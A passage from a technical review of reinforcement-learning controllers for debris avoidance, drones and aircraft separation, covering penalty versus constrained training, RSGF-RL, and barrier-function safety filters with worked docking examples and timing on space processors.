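The last column is the total fuel divided by the fuel per maneuver, so it is only as exact as the rounded totals. On the historical data, the learned policy used less fuel per maneuver but more overall because it moved the satellite far more often. Each extra maneuver also interrupts the mission and needs its own screening against other objects.

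The savings per maneuver depend on another simplification. In these runs, every burn shifts the satellite by the same angle along its orbit, although greater uncertainty about the debris's position usually requires a larger shift. For example, two objects with a combined radius of 5 meters are on course for a direct hit, and a burn must reduce the collision probability to 3 in a million. If the standard deviation is one kilometer three days ahead, the required miss is about 1.7 kilometers. If it has shrunk to 140 meters one day ahead, about 460 meters is enough. Even if the whole shift counts as clearance, the early burn must change the satellite's velocity by 4.3 millimeters per second, while the later burn, made with better information, needs a change of only 3.5.

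Ferrara and colleagues also ran a variation that computes the shift for each conjunction. Across 1,000 simulated conjunctions, the learned policy used less fuel in total than the baseline at every weight $\eta$. But it maneuvered less often than the baseline when the risk was high, and more often when the risk was low. At least part of the fuel saving may therefore have come from skipping burns that the satellite should have made.

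The paper does not derive a bound on the probability of collision, although its summary says that the learned policy achieves equal if not higher collision risk guarantees. These guarantees are test results. The evaluation sorts the policy's decisions by whether the risk turned out to be high or low, and compares the shares with the baseline's. With the default settings, more than 80 percent of both policies' maneuvers came in high-risk cases, and the baseline had a 7.4 percent lower rate of unnecessary ones. The baseline also scored better in the variation with computed shifts. "High risk" means a calculated probability above the threshold, so even a perfect score would be subject to any error in the covariance.

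### Noisy tracking and doubtful error estimates

Georges and Abdin study what to do when observations are noisy or missing, which the two-number model mostly omits. Their policy can command a velocity change in any direction. Its measurements get worse with distance. In the medium setting, a reading at 1,000 kilometers has a 75 percent chance of dropping out, in which case the last value is used instead. Readings that arrive have errors as large as the quantity being measured. A Kalman filter combines the measurements into an estimated position and a covariance.

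The collision probability makes a poor training signal because it is almost flat when the objects are far apart. The reward uses a substitute instead:

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12 d_M^2\right)$$

where $d_M$ is the predicted miss measured in standard deviations. This has a useful side effect. When tracking gets very poor, the collision probability falls toward zero, but the substitute rises toward 1, so the policy pays a penalty for not knowing. By default, however, the simulator computes the penalty from the noisy observations and not from the true positions. If the filter is overconfident, the penalty can vanish in exactly the encounters that need it.

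One study compared a transformer, which can weigh many past observations, with a simple network that uses only the current one. Each network flew 384 new encounters in each of five sensing conditions, drawn from the same distribution as the training set. Both kept the estimated collision probability below 1 in 10,000 in every encounter, so the safety measure did not distinguish them. The transformer used about 6 percent less fuel than the simple network in the medium condition and 2 percent more in the worst condition.

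The average closest approaches of 11 to 15 kilometers suggest that both networks learned to get well clear. The estimated collision probabilities are harder to interpret, because by the end of training they were highest with nearly perfect sensing, at around 5 in 100,000, and below 1 in a million with very poor sensing. Somewhat wider misses with poor sensing may explain this, but greater uncertainty also lowers a calculated probability. The smallest true distance over all the encounters would be more informative. Georges and Abdin describe the safety guarantees as empirical, not formal.

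*Deep Contextual Bandits for Robust Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres* (Romagnoli, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, addresses the possibility that the covariance in the message is wrong. In the earlier example of a 200-meter predicted miss, a standard deviation of 50 meters made the conjunction look harmless. If the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 50 meters to a kilometer, the worst-case collision probability is about 1 in 4,300. A numerical method can search for the burn that minimizes this worst-case probability, but it is too slow for large numbers of conjunctions. Romagnoli trained a network to propose a nearly optimal burn in under a second.

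The network is a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning with a single decision per episode. For each conjunction, it chooses a maneuver and receives a reward, so it cannot learn when waiting for another message would be worthwhile, which is the subject of Ferrara and colleagues' model. On synthetic, nearly circular low orbits, it minimized the worst-case collision probability in over 90 percent of test cases. "Worst case" refers to the assumed range of errors within one conjunction, so it does not cover the test cases, up to a tenth of the total, in which the network missed the minimum. Even reaching the minimum does not ensure that the probability is below an operator's threshold.

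### From camera images to velocity commands

A drone indoors has no conjunction messages and often no satellite navigation, so its policy may have to work from images. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller called *SIGN* to search an unfamiliar building until the drone's camera view matches a given photograph. They used proximal policy optimization on 72 simulated interiors. The network receives the current camera image and the photograph, keeps a memory of earlier camera images, and outputs a forward speed of up to 0.25 meters per second and a turn rate of up to 15 degrees per second.

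The drone receives a reward for progress toward the target, gains 2.5 points for reaching it and loses 0.01 points per step. Yan and colleagues deliberately left out a collision penalty because it would have discouraged the drone from exploring narrow rooms. The policy found the target in 86 percent of attempts in simulated buildings it had not trained on, and in about 65 percent in two other collections of buildings. The simulator allows collisions, so a successful attempt can include scraping along a wall.

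Real flights add a separate safety module. It divides the central strip of the depth camera's image into 16 blocks and records the nearest distance in each, up to 3 meters. A second network, trained in the same simulator, combines these distances with the policy's command and outputs a collision score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the module slows the drone and turns it toward the safer side, repeating this up to five times. If the score is still too high, the module stops forward motion and lets the drone rotate on the spot.

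A score above 0.5 mostly means that something is closer than 0.9 meters, although Yan and colleagues call the score a probability. Half of its training signal comes from a formula that rises above 0.5 when the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.9 meters. The strip covers only a fifth of the image's height, which is about 20 centimeters at that distance for the depth camera on the real drone. A tabletop slightly below the camera's line of sight can be visible from three meters away but drop out of the strip as the drone approaches, and the module has no memory of it.

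Yan and colleagues tested the module in a flight simulator with poles as obstacles, and the drone completed 87 of 90 flights (96.7 percent). The three failures came mainly from late predictions. Sideways drift during rotation added to the risk because the camera only faces forward. In these tests, a simple rule that steered toward the goal at constant speed produced the commands, so the success rate describes the module without the learned navigation policy. They also flew the module and policy together on a real drone, with a laptop connected over Wi-Fi computing the commands, but do not report a failure rate for those flights. Because the module is itself a trained network, it can fail on unfamiliar input, as the policy can. Some filters for inspection spacecraft use a rule with a proof in place of a trained network.

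### From traffic reports to speed changes

Outdoors, a policy for avoiding other aircraft usually relies on the positions they broadcast. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, describe each nearby aircraft by its distance, bearing, closing speed and sideways speed. A transformer can process any number of these descriptions, whereas an earlier design could accept at most ten. At each decision, the policy changes the aircraft's speed by 5 knots or keeps it the same, and the aircraft may slow to a hover. To keep the policy from memorizing one layout, Aziz and Wei trained it on generated airspaces with different intersection angles and traffic densities.

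They distinguish a loss of separation, in which another aircraft enters a protected zone with a default radius of 5 nautical miles, from a near mid-air collision, in which it comes within 500 feet. Each near mid-air collision subtracts 100 points from the reward. The best version, with a single transformer layer, had a near-zero rate of near mid-air collisions. It still lost separation at times, though for shorter periods than versions with two or three layers. The rate of one failure is a poor guide to the rate of the other, because the protected zone's radius is about 60 times the 500-foot threshold.

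The penalty for an approaching conflict depends on a straight-line projection of both aircraft, the same simplification that limits TCAS, so it can miss a conflict that begins after a turn. Aziz and Wei also assume accurate positions and error-free communication. If speed changes are not enough, they rely on TCAS or ACAS X to command a climb or descent, so an aircraft without such a system would lack this last protection.

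Failure rates are hard to compare between such studies even when they use the same terms. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) counts any approach within 100 meters horizontally as a near mid-air collision, and Sharifi and colleagues use the same distance. The usual aviation definition has a horizontal limit of 152 meters and also a vertical limit.

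### The studies side by side

| Study | Learned task | Test setting | Failure measure | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | When to burn | 1,000 synthetic conjunctions; historical messages for fuel use | Decisions that do not match the final risk | Over 80% of maneuvers in high-risk cases; worse than the baseline when shifts vary | None; the term refers to a comparison with the baseline |
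| *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* | Continuous thrust in geostationary orbit | 1,000 simulated flights, perfect sensing | Entering the safety radius | 25 collisions, 5 fuel depletions | None |
| Georges and Abdin | Velocity changes under noisy tracking | 384 simulated encounters per sensing condition | Estimated collision probability above 1 in 10,000 | No violations | Empirical only |
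| Romagnoli | One burn per conjunction | Synthetic low orbits | Worst-case collision probability not minimized | Minimized in over 90% of cases | None for the remaining cases |
| Solomon and Paduraru | Low-thrust dodge and return | 30 simulated episodes | Distance under 2 km at sampled times; orbit not restored | No collisions recorded; return rate of 100% or 0% depending on thresholds | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Image-guided flight, with a learned safety module | 90 simulated flights of the module alone | Collision or goal not reached | 3 failures | None |
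| Aziz and Wei | Speed changes in shared airspace | Simulated traffic | Near mid-air collision; loss of separation | Near-zero rate of the first; some losses of separation | None; assumes a backup system |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Speed changes for two drone fleets | Simulated deliveries near Dallas | Approach within 100 m; loss of the 500 m margin | Resolved conflicts better than two rule-based methods | None |

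## What safety constraints in training achieve

Training made most of the learned controllers for debris and drones cautious by including a penalty in the reward for each violation. In constrained training, the engineer instead sets a limit on the average amount of violation, and the program searches for the penalty that enforces it.

### What a penalty achieves in a docking task

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark in which a 12-kilogram spacecraft must dock with another. The spacecraft follows the same equations of relative motion as an inspection craft, but without the sideways component, so it moves in two dimensions. Its commanded acceleration is the thrust divided by the mass.

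The target sits at the origin and circles the Earth about every 102 minutes ($n=0.001027$ radians per second). Each thrust component can range from −1 to 1 newton. The craft also has to obey a speed limit, in meters per second, that tightens as it approaches:

$$v\le 0.2+2n\rho$$

where $v$ is the craft's speed relative to the target and $\rho$ is its distance from the target in meters. This allows 22 centimeters per second at a distance of 10 meters and 20 at the target. Full thrust along one axis takes a craft at rest past the limit in under three seconds, and full reverse thrust can stop it again just as quickly. At these speeds, the orbital terms are more than 150 times weaker than the thrusters, so nothing in the physics forces the craft to speed.

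Mandal and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with ordinary proximal policy optimization. They then tested each network in 4,000 simulated trials of up to 2,000 steps. The craft started at rest, at most 10 meters from the target along each axis. The benchmark's reward depends on progress toward the target, success or failure, velocity change (a measure of fuel use) and the speed limit, according to a companion paper by Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*.

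| Neurons per hidden layer | Trials within the speed limit | Trials that docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docked almost every time, but their safety scores ranged from 5 to 100 percent and did not rise steadily with network size. The smallest network never broke the speed limit, but it rarely reached the target. Flying slowly did not ensure safety. The network with eight neurons per layer took nearly eight times as long to dock as the one with sixteen, but broke the limit in 89 percent of trials.

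With 4,000 trials, chance in the testing moves a 5 percent score by less than one percentage point, so the differences come from the networks. Size may not be the cause, because the table appears to show one trained network per size, and a second training run with another random seed could rank the sizes differently. The scores are also rounded to whole percentages, so a score of 100 percent could include up to 20 unsafe flights. Mandal and colleagues concluded that docking was easy to learn but safety was not, and then trained a controller together with a proof.

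### From a price to a limit

Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 for every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. With a penalty, the engineer picks a weight $\lambda$ and the program maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\right]$$

With constrained training, the engineer picks a budget $d$ instead, and the program solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

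A budget such as "at most 0.1 speeding steps per flight" is easier to derive from a requirement than a penalty of 40 points, because the budget has a meaning outside the simulator. The size of the penalty is meaningful only relative to the other rewards.

The usual way to solve the constrained problem turns it back into one with a penalty. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected reward and $C(\pi)$ for the expected cost, the program works on the Lagrangian

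$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The program changes the policy to increase $L$ and changes the multiplier $\lambda$, which must not be negative, to decrease $L$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so the best policy is the same as with an ordinary penalty of $\lambda$. Unlike an ordinary penalty, though, the program keeps adjusting the weight. As an example without discounting, suppose the budget is 0.1 speeding steps per flight, the multiplier starts at 1, and its learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5.

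1. The current policy flies a batch of dockings and speeds for 4.1 steps per flight on average. The program subtracts 1 point per speeding step from the rewards and updates the policy as usual.

2. It then updates the multiplier by
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big)$$
where $\hat C$ is the average cost in the batch. The policy was 4 steps over budget, so $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 3.

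3. Speeding now costs three times as much, and the policy slows down. The next batch averages 2.1 speeding steps, which raises $\lambda$ to 4. The one after that averages 0.5, and $\lambda$ reaches 4.2.

4. At that price, the policy stops speeding altogether. The batch cost is 0, which is 0.1 below budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 4.15. It continues to fall by 0.05 per clean batch until speeding pays again, and then the cycle repeats.

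The multiplier can rise quickly but falls slowly, because the cost can be far above a small budget but never more than 0.1 below it. After a high-cost batch, the policy may be overcautious for a long time. If speeding becomes worthwhile again when the multiplier falls to 3.5, the drop from 4.2 takes 14 zero-cost batches. A lower learning rate makes the swings smaller but leaves the policy unsafe for longer at the start.

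According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), proposed remedies include resetting the multipliers at every iteration, as Achiam and colleagues do, and adapting the learning process to the multiplier, as Chen and colleagues do.

Setting the violation budget to zero would express "never", but the Lagrange multiplier would then rise with every violation and never fall, even after many flights without one.

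### Why a policy within budget can still be unsafe

A policy that exceeds the speed limit for 10 steps in 1 percent of its flights averages 0.1 such steps per flight. This exactly meets the budget of 0.1, even if the policy speeds every time the craft starts in one small region. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* that it is hard to compute a threshold that guarantees the craft never visits an unsafe state.

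Satellites have the same problem. Mu and colleagues used constrained training, with costs for collision probability and energy, to produce a debris-avoidance policy that Lu and colleagues review. The policy network uses long short-term memory to process its inputs as a sequence. It was trained with P3O, a version of proximal policy optimization that has no drifting multiplier. P3O instead applies a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget, and no penalty when the policy is within budget.

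A limit on average collision probability is much weaker than NASA's threshold, which applies to each conjunction. A policy could keep its average at 1 in 10,000 by leaving 99 conjunctions with almost no risk and one with a risk of 1 in 100.

The program also has to estimate the expected cost from a batch of flights. The earlier policy speeds in 1 percent of flights and exactly meets its budget. A batch of 100 flights has a 37 percent chance of containing no speeding, in which case the multiplier falls as if the policy were perfectly safe. Larger batches help with failures this common, but if a failure happens once in 10,000 flights, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 flights will not contain it.

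Training also tends to produce a policy whose cost is close to the limit, either above or below it. When speeding earns reward, the multiplier falls until the policy speeds about as much as the limit allows. An engineer who needs a cost of at most 0.1 should therefore train with a lower limit and measure the final policy's cost in separate tests.

The program may also meet the budget only on average over training. For example, a craft might have just two sensible policies: a fast one that earns 10 points and speeds for one step per flight, and a slow one that earns 5 points and never speeds. The slow policy is better when the penalty per speeding step is above 5 points, and the fast one is better when it is below 5. If each update found the best policy for the current penalty, training would repeat a cycle of one fast update followed by nine slow ones. Speeding would average exactly 0.1 steps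 per flight, which meets the budget, but an engineer who saved the network after a fast update would get one that speeds ten times as much as the budget allows.

Real training changes a policy gradually, so the jumps are smaller, but the final network still isn't guaranteed to meet the limit. Policies also usually draw their commands at random during training, and the measured cost is for that random version, whereas an operator may prefer to fly only the average command.

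Finally, the expected cost depends on the mix of flights. Suppose the 1 percent of flights with 10 speeding steps are those in which the target tumbles. If tumbling targets make up 5 percent of real missions, the average rises to 0.5 steps per flight, five times the budget, even if the simulator models every flight correctly. Simulator errors can raise it further.

### Limits on the worst flights and on every state

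Training can constrain the cost of the worst flights instead of the average over all flights. Conditional value at risk is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of flights, such as the worst 1 percent. It distinguishes between policies that have the same average cost overall but differ in their worst flights.

| Policy | Average speeding steps per flight | Average in the worst 1% of flights |
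|---|---|---|
| 1 step in 10% of flights | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 steps in 1% of flights | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 steps in 0.01% of flights | 0.01 | 1 |

A limit of 1 on the last column rules out the second policy but allows the third, which fails badly once in 10,000 flights. The measure is still an average, but over only the worst 1 percent of flights. This also makes it harder to estimate, since the worst 1 percent of a batch of 1,000 is ten flights. Lu and colleagues recommend that studies with an expected-cost limit also report the violations in individual runs, and add a tail measure where it matters.

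Another approach applies the constraint to every state. Zeitler and colleagues describe one such method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning by Yu and colleagues, which requires the policy never to violate the safety rule from any state where safety is still possible. It does not discount later violations, and in this formulation safe behavior from many starting states cannot offset violations from a dangerous region. But the method still enforces its constraints with a version of the multiplier update, and training samples only some of the states. For a craft with continuous positions and velocities, safety between the sampled states depends on how well the network generalizes.

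Miller and colleagues prove a stronger result, which Zeitler and colleagues build on. If at least one policy is safe with probability 1, an engineer can modify the reward so that the best policy is also safe with probability 1 and performs at least as well as any other safe policy. This seems to contradict the earlier point that any finite penalty allows rare failures.

The difference is that the theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. Such a problem has finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state, so there is a smallest failure probability among the rules that can fail. If that probability is one in a million, and an unsafe rule can gain at most 10 points over a safe one, a penalty of more than 10 million points makes every unsafe rule score worse on average than a safe one (again ignoring discounting). A spacecraft with continuous positions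 has no such smallest probability. If its sensor errors are unbounded, there may be no policy that is safe with probability 1. The theorem is also about the best policy, which proximal policy optimization may not find.

Requiring a policy to eventually reach some state adds a difficulty. Zeitler and colleagues show that there may then be no best policy. For example, if a craft earns reward by inspecting a satellite and must dock at some point, it can always earn slightly more by docking one step later. They prove, again for finite problems, that an algorithm can get as close to the best possible reward as the engineer likes while meeting the requirement with probability 1. They also tested proximal policy optimization on several examples, including a satellite changing its orbit, and found it effective at producing near-optimal policies that satisfied the constraints.

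### Checking each training step

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents RSGF-RL (reinforcement learning with the robust safe gradient flow), a method intended to keep the policy within its limit throughout training. It tests each proposed change to the network's weights before making it, instead of using a multiplier that drifts from batch to batch.

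Let $V$ be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a policy within budget has $V\le 0$, and let $\nabla V$ be its slope with respect to the weights. Proximal policy optimization proposes a change that should raise the reward. RSGF-RL looks for the direction of change $\xi$ that is closest to the proposal and satisfies

$$\alpha V+\nabla V^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If the policy is well within budget, the first term is negative and the condition tolerates a change that raises the cost a little. If the policy is exactly at the limit, any change has to lower the predicted cost, and if it is over the limit, the change must lower it by more. The last term discourages large changes, for which the slope is a poor guide. When the original proposal passes the test, the program uses it as it is.

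Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is within budget, then with high probability the expected cost never exceeds the budget by more than a fixed margin during training. If the first policy is over budget, the excess shrinks toward that margin. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The slope of the expected cost must not change too abruptly as the weights change, and the training steps must be small enough for that rate of change.
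- An acceptable change must exist at every update.
- The estimates of the cost and its slope must have known limits on their size and on their bias. The margin grows with the bias.
- Every update must use enough independent flights.

The last assumption is very demanding. For a network with $D$ weights, one part of the condition on the number of flights is

$$N\ge\frac{2DB^2\ln(4D/\bar\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

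where $B$ bounds each entry of the estimated slope, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated sampling error and $\bar\delta$ is the allowed chance of a bad estimate at one update. Their drone policy has over 131,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and its training took about 4,000 updates. If $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a 95 percent guarantee over the whole of training would need around 640 million flights per update. In the experiment, each update used 24 steps from each of 8,192 simulators. Even with enough flights and no bias, the drone's settings would give a margin of at least 0.15 violating steps, three times the 5 percent chance of violation that the drone's constraint aims for.

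Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on flights and step size, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias. They also report that the policies were safer in practice than the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore explains why the method should work, but it does not guarantee that the network they flew is safe.

### From an expected cost to a probability

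The safety target is for the drone to complete a whole flight without a violation at least 95 percent of the time. The theory allows a direct constraint on this probability, but in the experiments this tended to stall learning, perhaps because a single yes or no per flight gives the program too little to learn from. Mestres and colleagues instead assigned a cost to each step. If $\delta$ is the allowed chance of violation and $M$ is the number of steps in a flight, the cost is $1-\delta/M$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/M$ for a safe one. If the expected total cost is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability of having any. In practice, they smooth the cost so that it also rewards keeping well clear of the boundary.

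This argument holds without discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound on the probability becomes $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

The drone acts 100 times a second in ten-second episodes, so $M=1{,}000$. With the training discount factor of 0.99, $\kappa$ is about 2,300. The bound on the probability of violation is then about 115, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. A violation in the last step of the flight has less than 1/20,000 the weight of one in the first, so in principle a policy could be unsafe at the end of every flight and still meet the constraint. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the bound would be 5.3 percent.

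The program that trained the drone accounts for late violations better than this suggests, because it averages the costs over successive 24-step stretches, including those near the end of a flight. But the proof uses a different quantity from that average. To use the bound, an engineer has to keep the discount factor very close to 1 or tighten the allowance per step, as Mestres and colleagues suggest.

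### The drone and humanoid experiments

The drone is a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. It has to hover at a target that changes every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles move at random and others head toward the drone. The policy commands a velocity, which the drone's own controller tracks. Coming within 10 centimeters of an obstacle or the arena's edge counts as a violation. During training, the simulator randomly varied the drone's thrust, drag and delays to prepare the policy for real flight.

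Mestres and colleagues compared RSGF-RL with ordinary proximal policy optimization with added penalties for entering the safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for crashing. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation over five training runs per method. This rate stayed low throughout training with RSGF-RL, while the penalized policy earned a higher return but was less safe. They plot the rates without stating percentages. Training became unstable when they increased the penalties, although they say more careful tuning might have helped.

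The cost can still be lower for a crash than for a near miss, because it counts violating steps. A drone moving at one meter per second crosses the 10-centimeter margin in a tenth of a second, so it accumulates about 10 violating steps before it hits the obstacle and the episode ends. A drone that hovers inside the margin for one second without touching anything accumulates 100. A crash also forfeits the task reward for the rest of the flight, which should discourage crashing even though it counts as the smaller violation of the safety constraint.

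A second set of experiments, on a humanoid robot, compares penalties and constraints more directly. The robot had to squat without lowering its base below 40 centimeters. RSGF-RL was safer than the Lagrangian method, with very similar performance. It was also safer and performed better than constrained policy optimization, an older method that limits each training step using an approximation of the constraint. The Lagrangian method used a single learning rate for its multiplier, so another setting might have narrowed the gap.

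Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as RSGF-RL and performed as well, but the right penalty weight was hard to find and depended strongly on the task. This fits the mathematics, since a Lagrangian method is itself a search for a penalty weight. For an engineer who can train many policies and test each one, the main benefit of a constraint may be a shorter search.

The policy trained with RSGF-RL avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena on the real Crazyflie without further training. Mestres and colleagues do not report how many flights it made, so the test shows that the policy can work on a real drone but gives no failure rate.

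## Correcting unsafe commands in flight

Constrained training makes unsafe commands rarer, but the finished network can still issue one. A safety filter, also called run time assurance, sits between the policy and the thrusters, checks each command, and changes any that would break a stated rule. The engineer then only has to prove properties of the filter, which is usually a short formula or a small optimization, and can treat the network as a black box.

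### Four designs

A switching filter keeps a simpler backup controller in reserve. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that simulates the policy's command for one step, then simulates the backup controller from the resulting state. If the backup would keep the craft safe from there, the filter lets the policy's command through. If not, the backup takes over. The filter therefore doesn't interfere with the policy until the last moment at which the backup can still keep the craft safe. The backup is usually worse at the task, and the check covers only the time the filter simulates.

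A barrier filter changes the command as little as possible. If the policy commands 1 newton of forward thrust and the safety rule allows at most 0.2, the thruster delivers 0.2. The filter finds the nearest allowed command by solving a small optimization problem at every step, with a control barrier function (a function of the state that is non-negative where the craft is safe) as the constraint.

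When the policy picks from a short list of actions, a shield can remove the unsafe ones before it chooses. For example, a drone policy might assign probabilities of 50 percent to climbing, 30 percent to descending and 20 percent to no change. If an aircraft is close below, the shield blocks descending, and the other two probabilities rise to 71 and 29 percent. The shield needs a model that predicts which actions lead to danger, and at least one action has to remain on the list.

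Engineers can also prove in advance that every controller in a small library keeps the craft inside a safe set, and then let the policy choose only among those controllers. Its choices need no correction in flight, but the policy is limited to what those controllers can do.

### One step at the docking speed limit

The docking task's speed limit makes a simple barrier function. With $\rho$ for the distance to the target and $v$ for the relative speed, let

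$$h = 0.2 + 2n\rho - v$$

so that $h$ is the margin below the limit, in meters per second. The craft obeys the limit as long as $h\ge 0$. A filter could forbid any decrease in $h$, but then a craft far below the limit could never speed up. The barrier condition is looser:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to its current size, so a margin that starts above zero never reaches zero in finite time. The constant $\alpha$ sets how early the filter starts correcting commands.

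Now put the craft 10 meters from the target, approaching head-on along the target's orbit at 0.22 meters per second. The limit there is 0.2205, which leaves a margin of 0.54 millimeters per second. The distance shrinks at speed $v$, and on this approach the orbital terms push sideways and do not change the speed at that instant. If $a$ is the commanded acceleration in the direction of motion,

$$\dot h = -2nv - a$$

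The barrier condition becomes

$$a \le \alpha h - 2nv$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the right-hand side is $0.27-0.45=-0.18$ millimeters per second squared, so the craft has to brake slightly. Its thruster can brake at up to 83 millimeters per second squared (1 newton on 12 kilograms), over 400 times as hard.

| Command | Acceleration (mm/s²) | Change in margin (mm/s²) | At least −0.27? |
|---|---|---|---|
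| Full thrust forward | +83 | −84 | No |
| Coast | 0 | −0.45 | No |
| Brake very gently | −0.10 | −0.35 | No |
| Brake gently | −0.20 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Full braking | −83 | +83 | Yes |

If the policy commands full thrust forward, the filter replaces it with braking at 0.18. If the policy commands full braking, the filter leaves the command unchanged. The filter also rejects coasting, even though the craft is still under the speed limit, because the limit falls as the craft gets closer and would drop below its speed in 1.2 seconds. With $\alpha=1$, coasting would pass at this moment and the filter would intervene slightly later.

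### The theorem and its conditions

*Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) states the standard theorem. It assumes that in every state some available command satisfies the barrier condition, that the slope of $h$ is not zero on the boundary of the safe set, and that the controller's commands don't jump as the state changes. Under these assumptions, a controller that always satisfies the barrier condition keeps the craft in the safe set forever, provided it starts there. The theorem places no conditions on the policy. It is about equations, and a real craft satisfies it only under four conditions.

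**The model has to be accurate to within a known error.** If an unknown push can accelerate the craft by as much as $\bar d$, the filter has to subtract $\bar d$ from the right-hand side of the condition and brake harder. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. If the forward thruster sticks open at 1 newton, the opposite thruster at full power can only cancel it, so the speed stays constant and the craft breaks the limit 1.2 seconds later. A working thruster can also be a problem, because the correction above needs about 2 millinewtons, which an on-off chemical thruster can deliver only as an average over very short pulses.

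**The state estimate has to be accurate.** If the speed reading in the example is 1 millimeter per second too low, the error exceeds the margin, and the filter would compute a positive $h$ for a craft that is already over the speed limit. An estimate that puts the craft 30 centimeters too far away has the same result, because it raises the computed limit by 0.6 millimeters per second. If the errors have known bounds, the filter can enforce the condition for the worst state within them. Here that would lower the allowed speed by only 1.6 millimeters per second.

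**A safe command has to exist.** The speed limit is easy in this respect because the thrusters are so much stronger than the orbital terms. Avoiding a collision is harder. Thrust changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so by the time the distance reaches its minimum, no command can help. Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, therefore limit the closing speed to what the craft can still brake away:

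$$\text{closing speed}\le\sqrt{2a_{\max}\,(\rho-15)}$$

where 15 meters is the distance at which the two spacecraft touch and $a_{\max}$ is the strongest braking available. At 20 meters from contact, this allows 1.83 meters per second. If the thruster is 5 percent weaker than the filter assumes, a craft at that speed hits the target at 0.41 meters per second. In their study a separate speed limit holds the craft to about 0.47 meters per second at that distance, which leaves far more room to stop.

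**The computation has to finish in time.** The theorem assumes the filter acts continuously. In the docking example, a craft that holds the corrected command for one second still has half its margin. After two seconds the margin is gone, and after ten the craft is 2 millimeters per second over the limit. Dunlap and colleagues' policy chose a command only every 10 seconds, so they ran the filter every second in between.

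### Timing on space processors

Processors that can withstand radiation are usually much slower than current ones, so engineers worried that a spacecraft could not solve an optimization problem at every step. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured the computation time in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*. They estimate that an inspection craft needs at most 10 commands per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each.

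On a radiation-tolerant board, a barrier filter with six constraints typically took 0.12 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 runs from states known to be safe took 0.40 milliseconds, and the slowest from other states took 0.42 milliseconds. The policy network took about 0.025 milliseconds. A version of the filter that simulates a backup controller instead of using a precomputed formula stayed below 10 milliseconds.

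A third version predicts the state one or ten seconds ahead, which suits a filter that acts less often. Its constraints are no longer linear, so it needs a more general solver. That solver usually finished within 15 milliseconds but sometimes ran until the 60-second cut-off, which is far too long for a craft that needs an answer in a tenth of a second.

The simple filter also had one bad result, a run that took 148 milliseconds on one of three commercial boards, which ran slower Python code. That run may have started from a state that was already unsafe. Dunlap and colleagues caution that a run could take longer than any they observed. A flight system therefore needs a deadline for the filter and a safe default command to use when the filter misses it.

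### When rules conflict

A real spacecraft has to obey many rules at once, though each may be easy to satisfy alone. The inspection craft in Dunlap and colleagues' study controls both its position and orientation, and its filter enforces nine kinds of rule, covering separation, speed, distance from the target, rotation, battery charge, temperature and camera direction. One rule requires the craft to stay on a path that would not hit the target within 500 seconds if its engines failed.

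The camera and the solar panels sit on the same side of this craft. That side must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun to protect the camera and less than 90 degrees away to charge the battery, which charges better at smaller angles. Angles between 40 and 90 degrees satisfy both rules. But the craft must also keep another side from overheating and rotate no faster than 2 degrees per second, and in some states no command meets all four requirements.

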